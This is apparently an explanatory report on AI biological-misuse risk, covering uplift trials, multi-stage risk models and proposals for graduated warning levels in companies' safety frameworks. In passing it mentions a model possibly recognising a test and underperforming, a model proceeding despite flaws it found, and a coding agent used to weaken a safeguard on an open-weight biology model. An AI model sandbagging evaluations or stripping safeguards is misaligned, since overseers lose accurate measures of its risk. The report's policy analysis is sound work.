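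Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer, not of the share of correct answers. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. The reported accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase.

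On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. But o3 alone scored 43.8%. On most of the other benchmarks, the models also outperformed the novices using them. A user can therefore get much less from a model than it is able to provide, perhaps by asking the wrong question or rejecting a correct answer. Uplift could rise without any new model if people learned to use the existing ones better.

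AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the paper the task was based on, so no one needed a model's help to find it.

Safeguards probably didn't lower the results much, since nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. The small sample is a greater weakness, because ten people produced the answers to six of the eight benchmarks. Participants also knew which tasks they were doing with AI, which may have affected their effort.

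### In the laboratory

Two small pilot studies came before the one large laboratory trial. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out some basic procedures and saw no uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little for Claude to improve. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought.

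The December 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had ten participants. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. By the end of a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three but describes only two successes. The researchers helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what people could do without that help.

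*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave participants goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI answers in search engines blocked. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

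The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large decrease and a large increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

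Other measures pointed to a modest benefit. In growing and maintaining cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for these people and tasks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

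Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed about the trial had expected more uplift than it found, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely, so they did not assume that risk rises in proportion to uplift.

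### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Whether the 2025 result still applies depends on why the models helped so little. If the obstacle was manual skill, a model with more knowledge might not help much more. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which supports the manual skill explanation because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found another cause by reviewing participants' conversations and lab notebooks for one task. The task began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI had asked for the right materials but only 12 finished the task, which seemed to show that most of them failed at the lab work.

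The notebooks showed that many had asked for several alternatives and then used the wrong ones, often after incorrect advice from a model. Only 29 people used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Counting only them, the success rate at the bench was up to 41%, not 21%. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, correcting this one common mistake could double the number of successes. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12.

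Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly worded questions better. They reasonably expect future trials to find more uplift, but no novice in their study went back to the laboratory with a 2026 model.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and call inexperience a weak form of protection. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The Active Site results partly support this. More than half of the participants without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But about 94% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a fully equipped laboratory.

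### Comparing model generations

The trials differ in much more than the model.

| Trial | Models | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack plans | 2023 | 36, mixed expertise | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, written answers | GPT-4 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, attack plans | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Novices | 2.53 times the control score |
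| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | First half of 2025 | 57 novices | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% |
| Los Alamos, laboratory | ChatGPT o1 | 10 novices | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Mid-2025 | 153 novices | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |

Differences in method may explain the apparent jump in attack-plan results between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic removed its model's safeguards while RAND did not, and the two used different grading schemes. In the 2025 trials, models of the same generation had a large effect on written work and little or none on completed laboratory work. The choice of task therefore affected measured uplift about as much as two years of progress in AI.

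Repeating the Active Site trial with newer models would be far more useful, because the participants and tasks could stay the same. No laboratory trial of that size seems to have tested 2026 models, though companies have run smaller studies of them and the AI developer Reflection ran a trial with its Beam model.

Even repeating the trial might not settle the question. If the new estimate had the same margin of error as the 1.42 estimate, it would have to reach about 3.5 for the difference between the two trials to be statistically significant, so a real doubling of uplift could go undetected.

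Researchers need at least three trials to tell a jump from a smooth rise, because they have to compare uplift's growth over two periods. With the same margin of error, they could detect a difference only if the growth factor in one period were at least about 4.7 times that in the other. If the estimate rose from 1.4 to 2 between the first two trials, it would have to reach about 13 in the third to show a jump. Larger trials, or tasks that more people can complete, would let researchers detect smaller changes.

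At METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the Active Site trial's organisers proposed running such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the organiser thought a shortage of skilled staff was a greater obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out during that trial. If uplift rose sharply between two half-yearly trials, researchers would not learn whether one model or several had caused the rise.

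They would also learn it only after people had been using those models for months. The organiser thought this delay might be tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards. It would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

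## Can gradual capability gains cause a sudden rise in danger?

AI models could improve steadily while the danger from them rises steeply, because danger depends on more than what a model can do. People who argue about this often merge three curves that can have very different shapes. The first is model capability, or how well a model does biological tasks. The second is an attacker's chance of success with the model's help. The third is expected harm to society, which also depends on how many people try and how much damage a successful attack does.

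Benchmarks measure capability, and laboratory trials give partial evidence of an attacker's chance of success. Researchers cannot measure expected harm directly, so they have to model it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm AI adds is expected harm with AI minus expected harm without it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes related models of cyberattacks that split N into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. AI could raise any of these figures. If a model doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, expected harm would quadruple.

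### The case for gradual danger

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist, uses drug discovery to argue that reasoning can't replace slow experiments. The perfect drug for a given disease may exist among the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like small molecules. Even a superhuman model could not efficiently find it by reasoning alone, because biology is too complex to predict without sampling from the real world.

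The biologist takes two examples from Mechanize, an AI company that sponsored the post. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research. A scanner needs a supply of liquid helium to cool its magnets, very sensitive radio electronics, and affordable computers to turn the signals into images. Such computers did not exist until the 1970s. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. If technology advances this way, a brilliant model cannot skip the intermediate steps, and society can watch them happen.

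However, the MRI example also shows that gradual progress in each component can lead to a sudden change in what people can do with them together. Despite decades of progress in magnets and electronics, scanners became possible only once computers were good enough.

SecureBio expects danger to grow gradually for a different reason. In cybersecurity, a model can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and run the attack, all inside a computer system. Biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and do physical work, so a new capability has less immediate effect. But SecureBio fears a "Bio Mythos" moment, named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws caught governments unprepared. Even if danger grew gradually, governments might notice it only when a particular release alarmed them, and then have to improvise.

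In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) called for "whole-chain risk analysis". They argued that access to information is only an early stage of an attack, which also requires materials, specialised skills and a laboratory. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and access. Their conclusion that AI posed no immediate risk applied to the models of 2024 and is now out of date, but their advice to analyse the whole chain is still sound.

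Considering the whole chain doesn't always support the gradual view. Peppin and colleagues expected specialised biology models to improve irregularly, because biological data is expensive and much of it is private. They concluded that the risk from such models was "less likely to emerge at a predictable pace".

### Five stages in a row

An attacker's chance of success can rise much faster than the model's ability at each stage. In an invented example, a project has five stages that must all succeed, and each has the same independent chance of success, p. The chance of completing the project is then p⁵. If 20 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p⁵)²⁰.

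| Chance at each stage | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | Average number of successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00032 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | Over 99% | 6.6 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the chance of success at each stage rises fourfold, while the chance of completing the project rises about a thousandfold. Expected harm would rise by the same factor if the number of attempts and the harm from each success stayed the same.

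The rise is steep but takes several years. If the chance of passing each stage started at 0.2 and rose by 0.1 a year, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts in a year succeeded would rise from 0.6% to 5%, 19%, 47% and then 80%. The increase would be about four percentage points in the first year and 33 in the fourth. Anyone who could measure the chance of passing each stage would have several years of warning, which supports the biologist's hope for a measured response.

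Anyone who waited for an attack would have much less warning. Even in the year when the risk reached 19%, there would be an 81% chance that every attempt failed, so the absence of a successful attack would be weak evidence that the danger had not grown.

### A bottleneck

The result is different if one stage is much harder than the rest. If four stages each have a 0.8 chance of success and the fifth has a 0.01 chance, the chance of completing the project is 0.004, and 20 attempts have an 8% chance of at least one success. An AI model could make success at the four easier stages almost certain and still leave the overall chance below 0.01.

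Suppose the chance at the hard stage then rises to 0.1. The chance of completing the project becomes 0.04, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts rises from 8% to 57%. If the chance at each of the other four stages had still been 0.2, the same change would have raised the chance of a success in 20 attempts to only 0.3%. Progress on the easier stages may therefore seem harmless for years, but it determines how much the danger rises when the hard stage becomes easier.

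Anterola and colleagues think biology now has such a bottleneck. AI helps substantially with the stages that mainly require information, but its measured effect on a whole attack is still small and uncertain because the physical work remains difficult and tacit knowledge remains hard to acquire. They warn that these obstacles are eroding, and call the reassurance drawn from them a "time-limited assumption".

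Few tests measure the difficult stages, so the danger could rise sharply with no unusual change in benchmark scores. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical biology threshold that every company could use, but gave up because there was no existing test that covered every stage, was widely accepted and left room for better models to score higher.

### What the independence assumption hides

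The example assumes that a person's chance of passing each stage doesn't depend on whether they passed the earlier ones. But someone skilled enough to pass one difficult stage is probably more likely to pass another. In an extreme case, 20 of every 100 people would pass all five stages and the other 80 would fail all five. The average chance of passing each stage would still be 0.2, but a randomly chosen person would also have a 0.2 chance of completing the project, rather than 0.00032.

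Anterola and colleagues avoid this error by using conditional probabilities. For each stage, they ask how likely a person is to succeed after passing all the earlier ones, with separate estimates for novices, experts and other groups. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct overall chance of success, but researchers must rely on expert judgment to estimate them. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no record of successes and failures to check those estimates against, unlike in cybersecurity.

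A person may also have several ways to pass a stage. If five independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of working and the person can try them all, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Trying again after a failure can have the same effect. A stage may therefore offer much less protection than it appears to when researchers consider only one route or one try.

The 20 attempts may not be independent either. If everyone relied on the same AI model, they might all make the same mistake. Suppose each stage has a 0.5 chance and the 20 people always succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success falls from 47% to 3%, but the average number of successes remains 0.6, because whenever one person succeeds, all 20 do. A new version of the model that corrected the shared mistake would help all of them at once.

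### Estimates of the real risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied similar reasoning to epidemics caused by individuals or groups of up to five people. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single technical step blocks every attempt. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that removing several slices can increase the risk much more than removing one.

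Righetti considered a future in which AI helped with attack planning and enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. The estimated number of people able to engineer a virus rose 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grew less than the number of capable people because Righetti assumed those without a biology PhD were much less likely to try. If AI also helped people discover dangerous new viruses, expected deaths reached 50,000.

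These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the chance of an epidemic with AI help ran from 0.15% to 13% a year. The estimates also compare two situations without specifying the time between them, so the sevenfold increase could happen suddenly or over a decade of slow progress.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

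The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site laboratory trial. They put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These estimates lie close to a straight line, so the forecasters apparently did not expect the danger to jump once novices reached some level of skill, though three points are too few to rule out a jump between them. The risk rose about fourfold while the success rate rose tenfold, probably because the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents and because skilled attackers are dangerous whatever novices can do.

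### Releases and access

Capability gains can speed up. Anterola and colleagues examined the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of general AI ability. The score rose 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), about 2.7 times the rate between two earlier Claude models. The index doesn't measure biology, and even this acceleration fits the biologist's view that progress is fast but gradual.

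Access can change much more abruptly than capability. A company may test a model in private for months and then release it to millions of people in one day. Anterola and colleagues represent access with a factor that multiplies the harm AI adds. They set the factor at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers and lower for a model with restricted access. It can be above 1 for an open-weight model, because people can copy the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. If the factor were 0.01 for a small group of trusted partners, a public release without stronger safeguards would multiply the added harm by 100, even if the model had not improved. The failure of an effective filter could have a similar result.

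However, a hundred times as many users need not mean a hundred times as many attackers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that US universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, and expertise has spread in the 25 years since without a corresponding rise in attacks.

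This comparison is less reassuring if Amodei is right that trained biologists rarely have the motive, because their record is then weak evidence of what other people would do with similar abilities. An attack would also take time to prepare. A public release could therefore cause a sudden rise in the opportunity for attacks, followed by a slower and much smaller rise in attempts.

### Agents and specialist tools

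A sudden rise in danger could also come from connecting systems that already exist. Biosecurity researchers used to associate chatbots with the risk from novices, and specialised biological models with the risk from experts. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that AI agents blur this distinction. An agent that can write code and complete long tasks can operate the specialised models itself, which lets novices use tools they do not understand and experts examine many more designs.

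A Transformer reporter with a PhD in neuroscience looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and struggled to understand the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run such tools and explain the results in ordinary language. If the bottleneck is that these tools are hard to use, an agent could remove it without any improvement in the biological model.

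Agents could also help people modify specialised models or build new ones. In a small case study by Righetti and colleagues, an AI engineer with no biology experience used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard on an open-weight biological model in one weekend. The researchers thought this added little risk because better models were already public, but the result suggested that developers should stop relying on the difficulty of coding for protection.

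Data may be a more durable obstacle. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 would cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. The protein data it was trained on took decades of scientific work and cost about $12 billion. If a harmful ability depends on data that nobody has collected, better coding agents will make little difference. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong bottleneck, though they are unsure. This bottleneck could ease suddenly, because a single publication can make a dataset available to everyone.

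Agents still have clear limits. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported that models tested by the UK AI Security Institute answered biology questions better than before but struggled to complete a design task from start to finish. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that some experts would prefer specialised research tools that do not act on their own, because autonomy makes AI harder to predict. It also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons or would within two to three years.

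### What remains physical

The usual reply is that better software doesn't remove the need for physical work, materials and tacit skill. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of dust, which can contaminate an experiment. Experienced scientists know when to change their gloves, and may notice that the ventilation is bringing in dust from a building site next door. A novice might not think to mention these details to an AI model, which could then give sound advice that doesn't address the actual problem.

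Ho and Berg consider this objection and a related one, that laboratories are expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. They take both seriously but doubt that either is decisive. Expert virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Someone with a legitimate job in one might lack only the knowledge that a model could supply. A model could therefore make a large difference to that person even if it makes little difference to someone without laboratory access.

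Automation could also turn physical obstacles into problems that software can solve. Some companies already let researchers run experiments remotely with laboratory robots, though Transformer reports that much biological work is still too complex to automate fully. The biologist's argument is more persuasive for robots than for software, because people have to build, test and pay for robots. But once an automated laboratory exists, its operator can offer it to many customers at once.

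Governments can also deliberately keep a bottleneck in place. Righetti and colleagues recommend controls where digital work becomes physical, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and supervising remote laboratories, because these would be harder for agents to bypass than software safeguards. In the five-stage example, a control that reduced the chance of success at one stage from 0.8 to 0.01 would cut the chance of completing the project from 0.33 to 0.004. Even if AI then made success at the other four stages certain, the chance of completing the project would rise only to 0.01.

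## Should warnings come in degrees rather than at one line?

If danger can rise steeply while models improve steadily, a warning that waits for proof of danger may come too late. A proposal published online in June 2026 would add intermediate levels below the existing thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. Companies would keep those thresholds as red lines but also commit in advance to respond to partial evidence. The result would be a graduated warning instead of a step-function warning, which is either off or on.

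### An uneven burden of proof

The proposal starts from the fact that nobody can ethically test whether a model could take a team all the way from an idea to a working biological weapon, so companies test parts of the process. A company needs evidence about nearly all of those parts to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but one missing or doubtful part is enough to conclude that it hasn't. The proposal's author thinks this biases companies towards "not crossed" even when they act in good faith.

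Part of this is sound reasoning rather than bias. Suppose CB-2 required four separate abilities, and a company was 80% confident that its model had each one, independently of the others. It should then be only 41% confident that the model had all four, so "not crossed" would be more likely to be correct. But the company would give the public the same answer if its confidence were 1%, and a 41% chance of such a dangerous ability calls for much stronger protection than a 1% chance.

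The burden of proof also depends on what a company assumes when it is unsure. Anthropic's 2024 rule that staff must show a model to be sufficiently far from a threshold reversed the burden for Claude Opus 4, but it had less effect at CB-2. Anterola and colleagues record that Anthropic called its case for ruling out CB-2 "less clear" for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, yet treated neither model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic still decided what counted as sufficiently far, and finding that a model had crossed would have required the full set of CB-2 protections. Intermediate levels would let a company take moderate measures when it has only moderate evidence.

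### Triggers that a company can measure

The proposal ties each level to data a company can collect, such as how long people take to complete a task with the model and how much human correction the model's work needs. Each trigger would concern a particular bottleneck, perhaps with separate triggers for knowledge and practical execution. The company would say beforehand which result raises the level and which protections follow. Once a model reached a trigger, the company would have to justify not raising the level.

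The author admits lacking the expertise to set the levels and accepts that companies would still need to use judgment. The main benefit is that a company would have less freedom to decide, after seeing its results, which ones matter.

Earlier papers proposed versions of this idea. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, divide each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model would need first, and sort these into zones by their distance from a red line. Companies would report them to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests found them, and would protect the information more strictly as a model came closer to the line. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends that standards bodies agree on a common list of these abilities, so that each company doesn't write its own. *Towards AI-45° Law*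 (2024) suggests a single "Yellow Line" below the red one. Models under it would need only basic testing.

These earlier schemes mostly track what a model can do. The June 2026 proposal also tracks what people can do with the model, which is a closer measure of uplift because novices often get much less from a model than it could provide.

### The same evidence under two systems

The proposal has no worked-out scale, so the table below uses an invented one. At Level 1, a model gives expert-level information. At Level 2, it makes a skilled team much faster at one difficult stage. At Level 3, it makes the team much faster at several difficult stages, with little human correction. CB-2 remains the red line above these levels. The evidence in the table comes from what Anthropic reported about Mythos 5 in June 2026.

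| Evidence | Step-function warning at CB-2 | Graduated warning |
|---|---|---|
| The model outscored expert virologists on a written test | Not enough to cross | Level 1 |
| Teams with the model took 16 hours over plans that graders thought would take 40 to 95 working days without AI | Not enough to cross | Level 2 |
| The model sometimes went ahead with plans despite finding flaws in them | Counts towards "not crossed" | Too much correction needed for Level 3 |
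| Nobody checked the model's designs in a laboratory | Leaves the crossing unproven | Level 2 stands, and the company explains how it will fill the gap |
| Overall report | Not crossed | Level 2, with the safeguards promised for that level |

Even the Level 2 result depends on judgment, because graders estimated the time saved. A company that wanted to use time to completion as a trigger would need a comparison group working without the model.

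Anthropic responded to this evidence with a broad biology filter, although its policy did not require one below CB-2. A graduated system might have led to the same filter, but Anthropic would have told outsiders beforehand what evidence would lead it to add the filter, and perhaps what evidence would let it narrow the filter later.

Anthropic has already described something like an intermediate level. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company repeated in its August risk report that its models may give significant uplift without meeting the CB-2 definition. Anthropic's policy attaches no separate safeguards to that finding.

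### What a biology trigger could measure

Anterola and colleagues found that no existing biology test is good enough to set a common threshold. Models can still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, and other organisations have validated it, but it covers only part of the process. Anthropic's uplift trials with experts are the most relevant, but no other company runs them and outsiders cannot repeat them. None of the candidate tests specifically measures the final stage of an attack.

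Anterola and colleagues described how a future trigger should work. Specialists would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and give a range for each estimate. A computer would then draw values from those ranges thousands of times and calculate the overall uplift each time. The warning would switch on if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a ratio fixed in advance. If that ratio were 2, for example, a 10% chance that the model at least doubled an attacker's chance of success would be enough. The rule would set the level of caution in advance, so the decision would depend less on the mood of whoever read the results.

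The uplift would also have to be in the stages that now stop most attackers, which involve physical work and tacit knowledge. Otherwise the warning could switch on just because models answer written questions well, which they already do. Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level scores on the virology test as necessary but not sufficient for a warning, so Level 1 in the table would trigger nothing under their rule.

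Nobody has yet produced the estimates this rule needs. A group of organisations led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research body, is working on the problem for the European Union.

### A precedent in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has better tests, which show how a graduated measure can give earlier warning. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026, but neither ever finished the whole attack. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

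The share of attempts that finished the attack was zero, zero again and then 60%, but the average number of steps rose well before April. This is probably the best evidence for graduated warnings, though the average didn't predict the success rate precisely. GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps but finished only two of ten attempts.

Anterola and colleagues propose several levels for cybersecurity, but even the lowest requires a finished attack, so it would not have given this earlier notice. They prefer a yes-or-no test because a company could easily dispute a specific percentage. They require the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky success doesn't decide the result. But with the statistical method they name, a single success always puts that limit above zero. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a 95% lower limit of about 0.3%.

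Their rule also sets how much computing power the model may use, because models finish the attack more often when they have more of it. Otherwise, a company could stay below the threshold by testing its model with less computing power.

### Early warnings in current frameworks

Several companies already have more than one biology threshold. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that such tiers can trigger safeguards well before risk becomes intolerable. But tiers such as OpenAI's High and Critical mostly describe different users or different weapons. Each warning still switches on all at once, so a model can come very close to the upper threshold without any change in its official status.

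Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a graduated system. It introduced a "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, below the existing critical level. A model reaches the tracked level if it creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". It reaches the critical level if the added expected harm is severe. Google requires safeguards at both levels, and at the critical level it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

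Google's scale measures the severity of harm, not the strength of the evidence. A model that might enable a catastrophe does not belong at the tracked level just because the evidence is incomplete.

Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are much more like the proposed triggers. An alert should go off when a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment. Google then judges how close the model is to that level and prepares a response. If it decides that the model is still far from it and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. The framework gives no figures for the biology alerts, so outsiders can't tell how much warning they provide.

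Anthropic once had a numerical margin under its first policy, which called for tests that would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale made a model dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not specify which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible for automated AI research, but makes no such suggestion for biology.

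At least one other framework has a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one developer for planning to measure accuracy on biology benchmarks without saying what accuracy would be concerning.

### Who judges the evidence

More warning levels won't help much if the evidence behind them is weak. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed with Anthropic's result but objected that it rested mostly on the opinions of a few experts. The same few people might also decide how much correction a model needed, and a level based on their opinions would be no more objective than the current verdict.

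The reviewers called for more experts and for new automated tests aimed at the bottlenecks to catastrophic harm. They knew of no new automated CB-2 test from Anthropic since 28 May 2026. They also suspected that an existing test of modelling and designing RNA sequences understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and about $50 worth of text. Comparing the $50 with scientists' pay, the reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with a larger budget. If a warning level depended on this test, the level could change with the budget.

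The reviewers had only public evidence, and wanted an independent assessor to see the private data and question the company. Anthropic has allowed this for another risk. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used non-public material to examine the company's claim that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. As of August, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had not asked for an outside audit of the company's risk reports, according to The Next Web.

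### Repeated alarms

People may stop paying attention if a warning accompanies every new model and no attack follows, a problem called warning fatigue. Warnings set at one line can cause it too. OpenAI treated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and Anthropic's CB-1 warning has stayed on since May 2025. A graduated warning could at least rise when the evidence changed.

Most of the lower levels need not be public alarms either. Pistillo and Stix propose that companies send early findings to government institutes, whose staff could investigate without alarming the public. Stating what each level means would also help. If Level 1 meant a 10% chance that a model gave dangerous help, about nine in ten models at that level should turn out not to give it, and those nine would not be false alarms. Specialists would probably understand this better than the public, which is a reason to announce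 only the higher levels widely.

### Precision that the data lack

Numbered levels can make weak measurements look exact. In Anthropic's trials with experts, uplift was 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just below a threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and underperformed. On a scale with many levels, these small changes would have looked real.

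In the largest laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the effect of AI on novices' success ran from 0.74 to 2.62. If the boundaries between warning levels were 1, 1.5 and 2, that result would be compatible with all four levels.

A single threshold is also subject to measurement error. A result of 1.97 is just as uncertain when 2 is the only line, and the whole response then depends on which side of the line the result falls on. With several levels, a small error usually changes the response by only one step. It is sensible to use two or three broad levels, the most that current biology data could support, and to publish the range of uncertainty with each result.

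### Levels that companies can move

A company that can rewrite a single threshold could also rewrite a series of them, and small changes to the lower levels may attract less attention. Anthropic's revision of CB-2 shows that such changes are hard to judge. A month before the change, the company wrote that under the old wording, taken "at face value", many models already gave significant help with novel weapons. It considered this reading too literal to capture the risk it cared about.

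Measurable triggers would make changes to them easier to see. If a company moved a limit on human correction from 20% to 10% of a model's work, anyone could compare the figures. Companies could also report each model under both the old and new definitions for a year after a change. Anterola and colleagues favour a common minimum standard that each company could exceed but not weaken.

California's AI safety law, SB-53, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a shared standard. A precise trigger in a company's framework might therefore be easier to enforce than a promise about models that "significantly help" with biological misuse. This also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

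### A late jump

A model could score below the lowest warning level on one test and be past the red line by the next. In 2024, Anthropic thought that lacking a reliable margin posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might later need numerical predictions. Tests can also stop detecting progress. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". That assessment did not concern biology, but a biology warning based on a saturated test would also stop rising as models improved.

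Intermediate levels cannot guarantee warning of a sudden jump in capability, so the proposal keeps the red lines. A model that skipped the lower levels would immediately require the strongest safeguards. The company would still have to respond, but with less time to prepare. It could reduce this problem by building the safeguards for each level before any model reached it.

Progress on the easier stages of an attack can make a later jump in risk larger. Strong results on those stages are therefore a good reason to test the hardest stage more often, even if they do not yet justify blocking more requests.

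## What happened when Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked?

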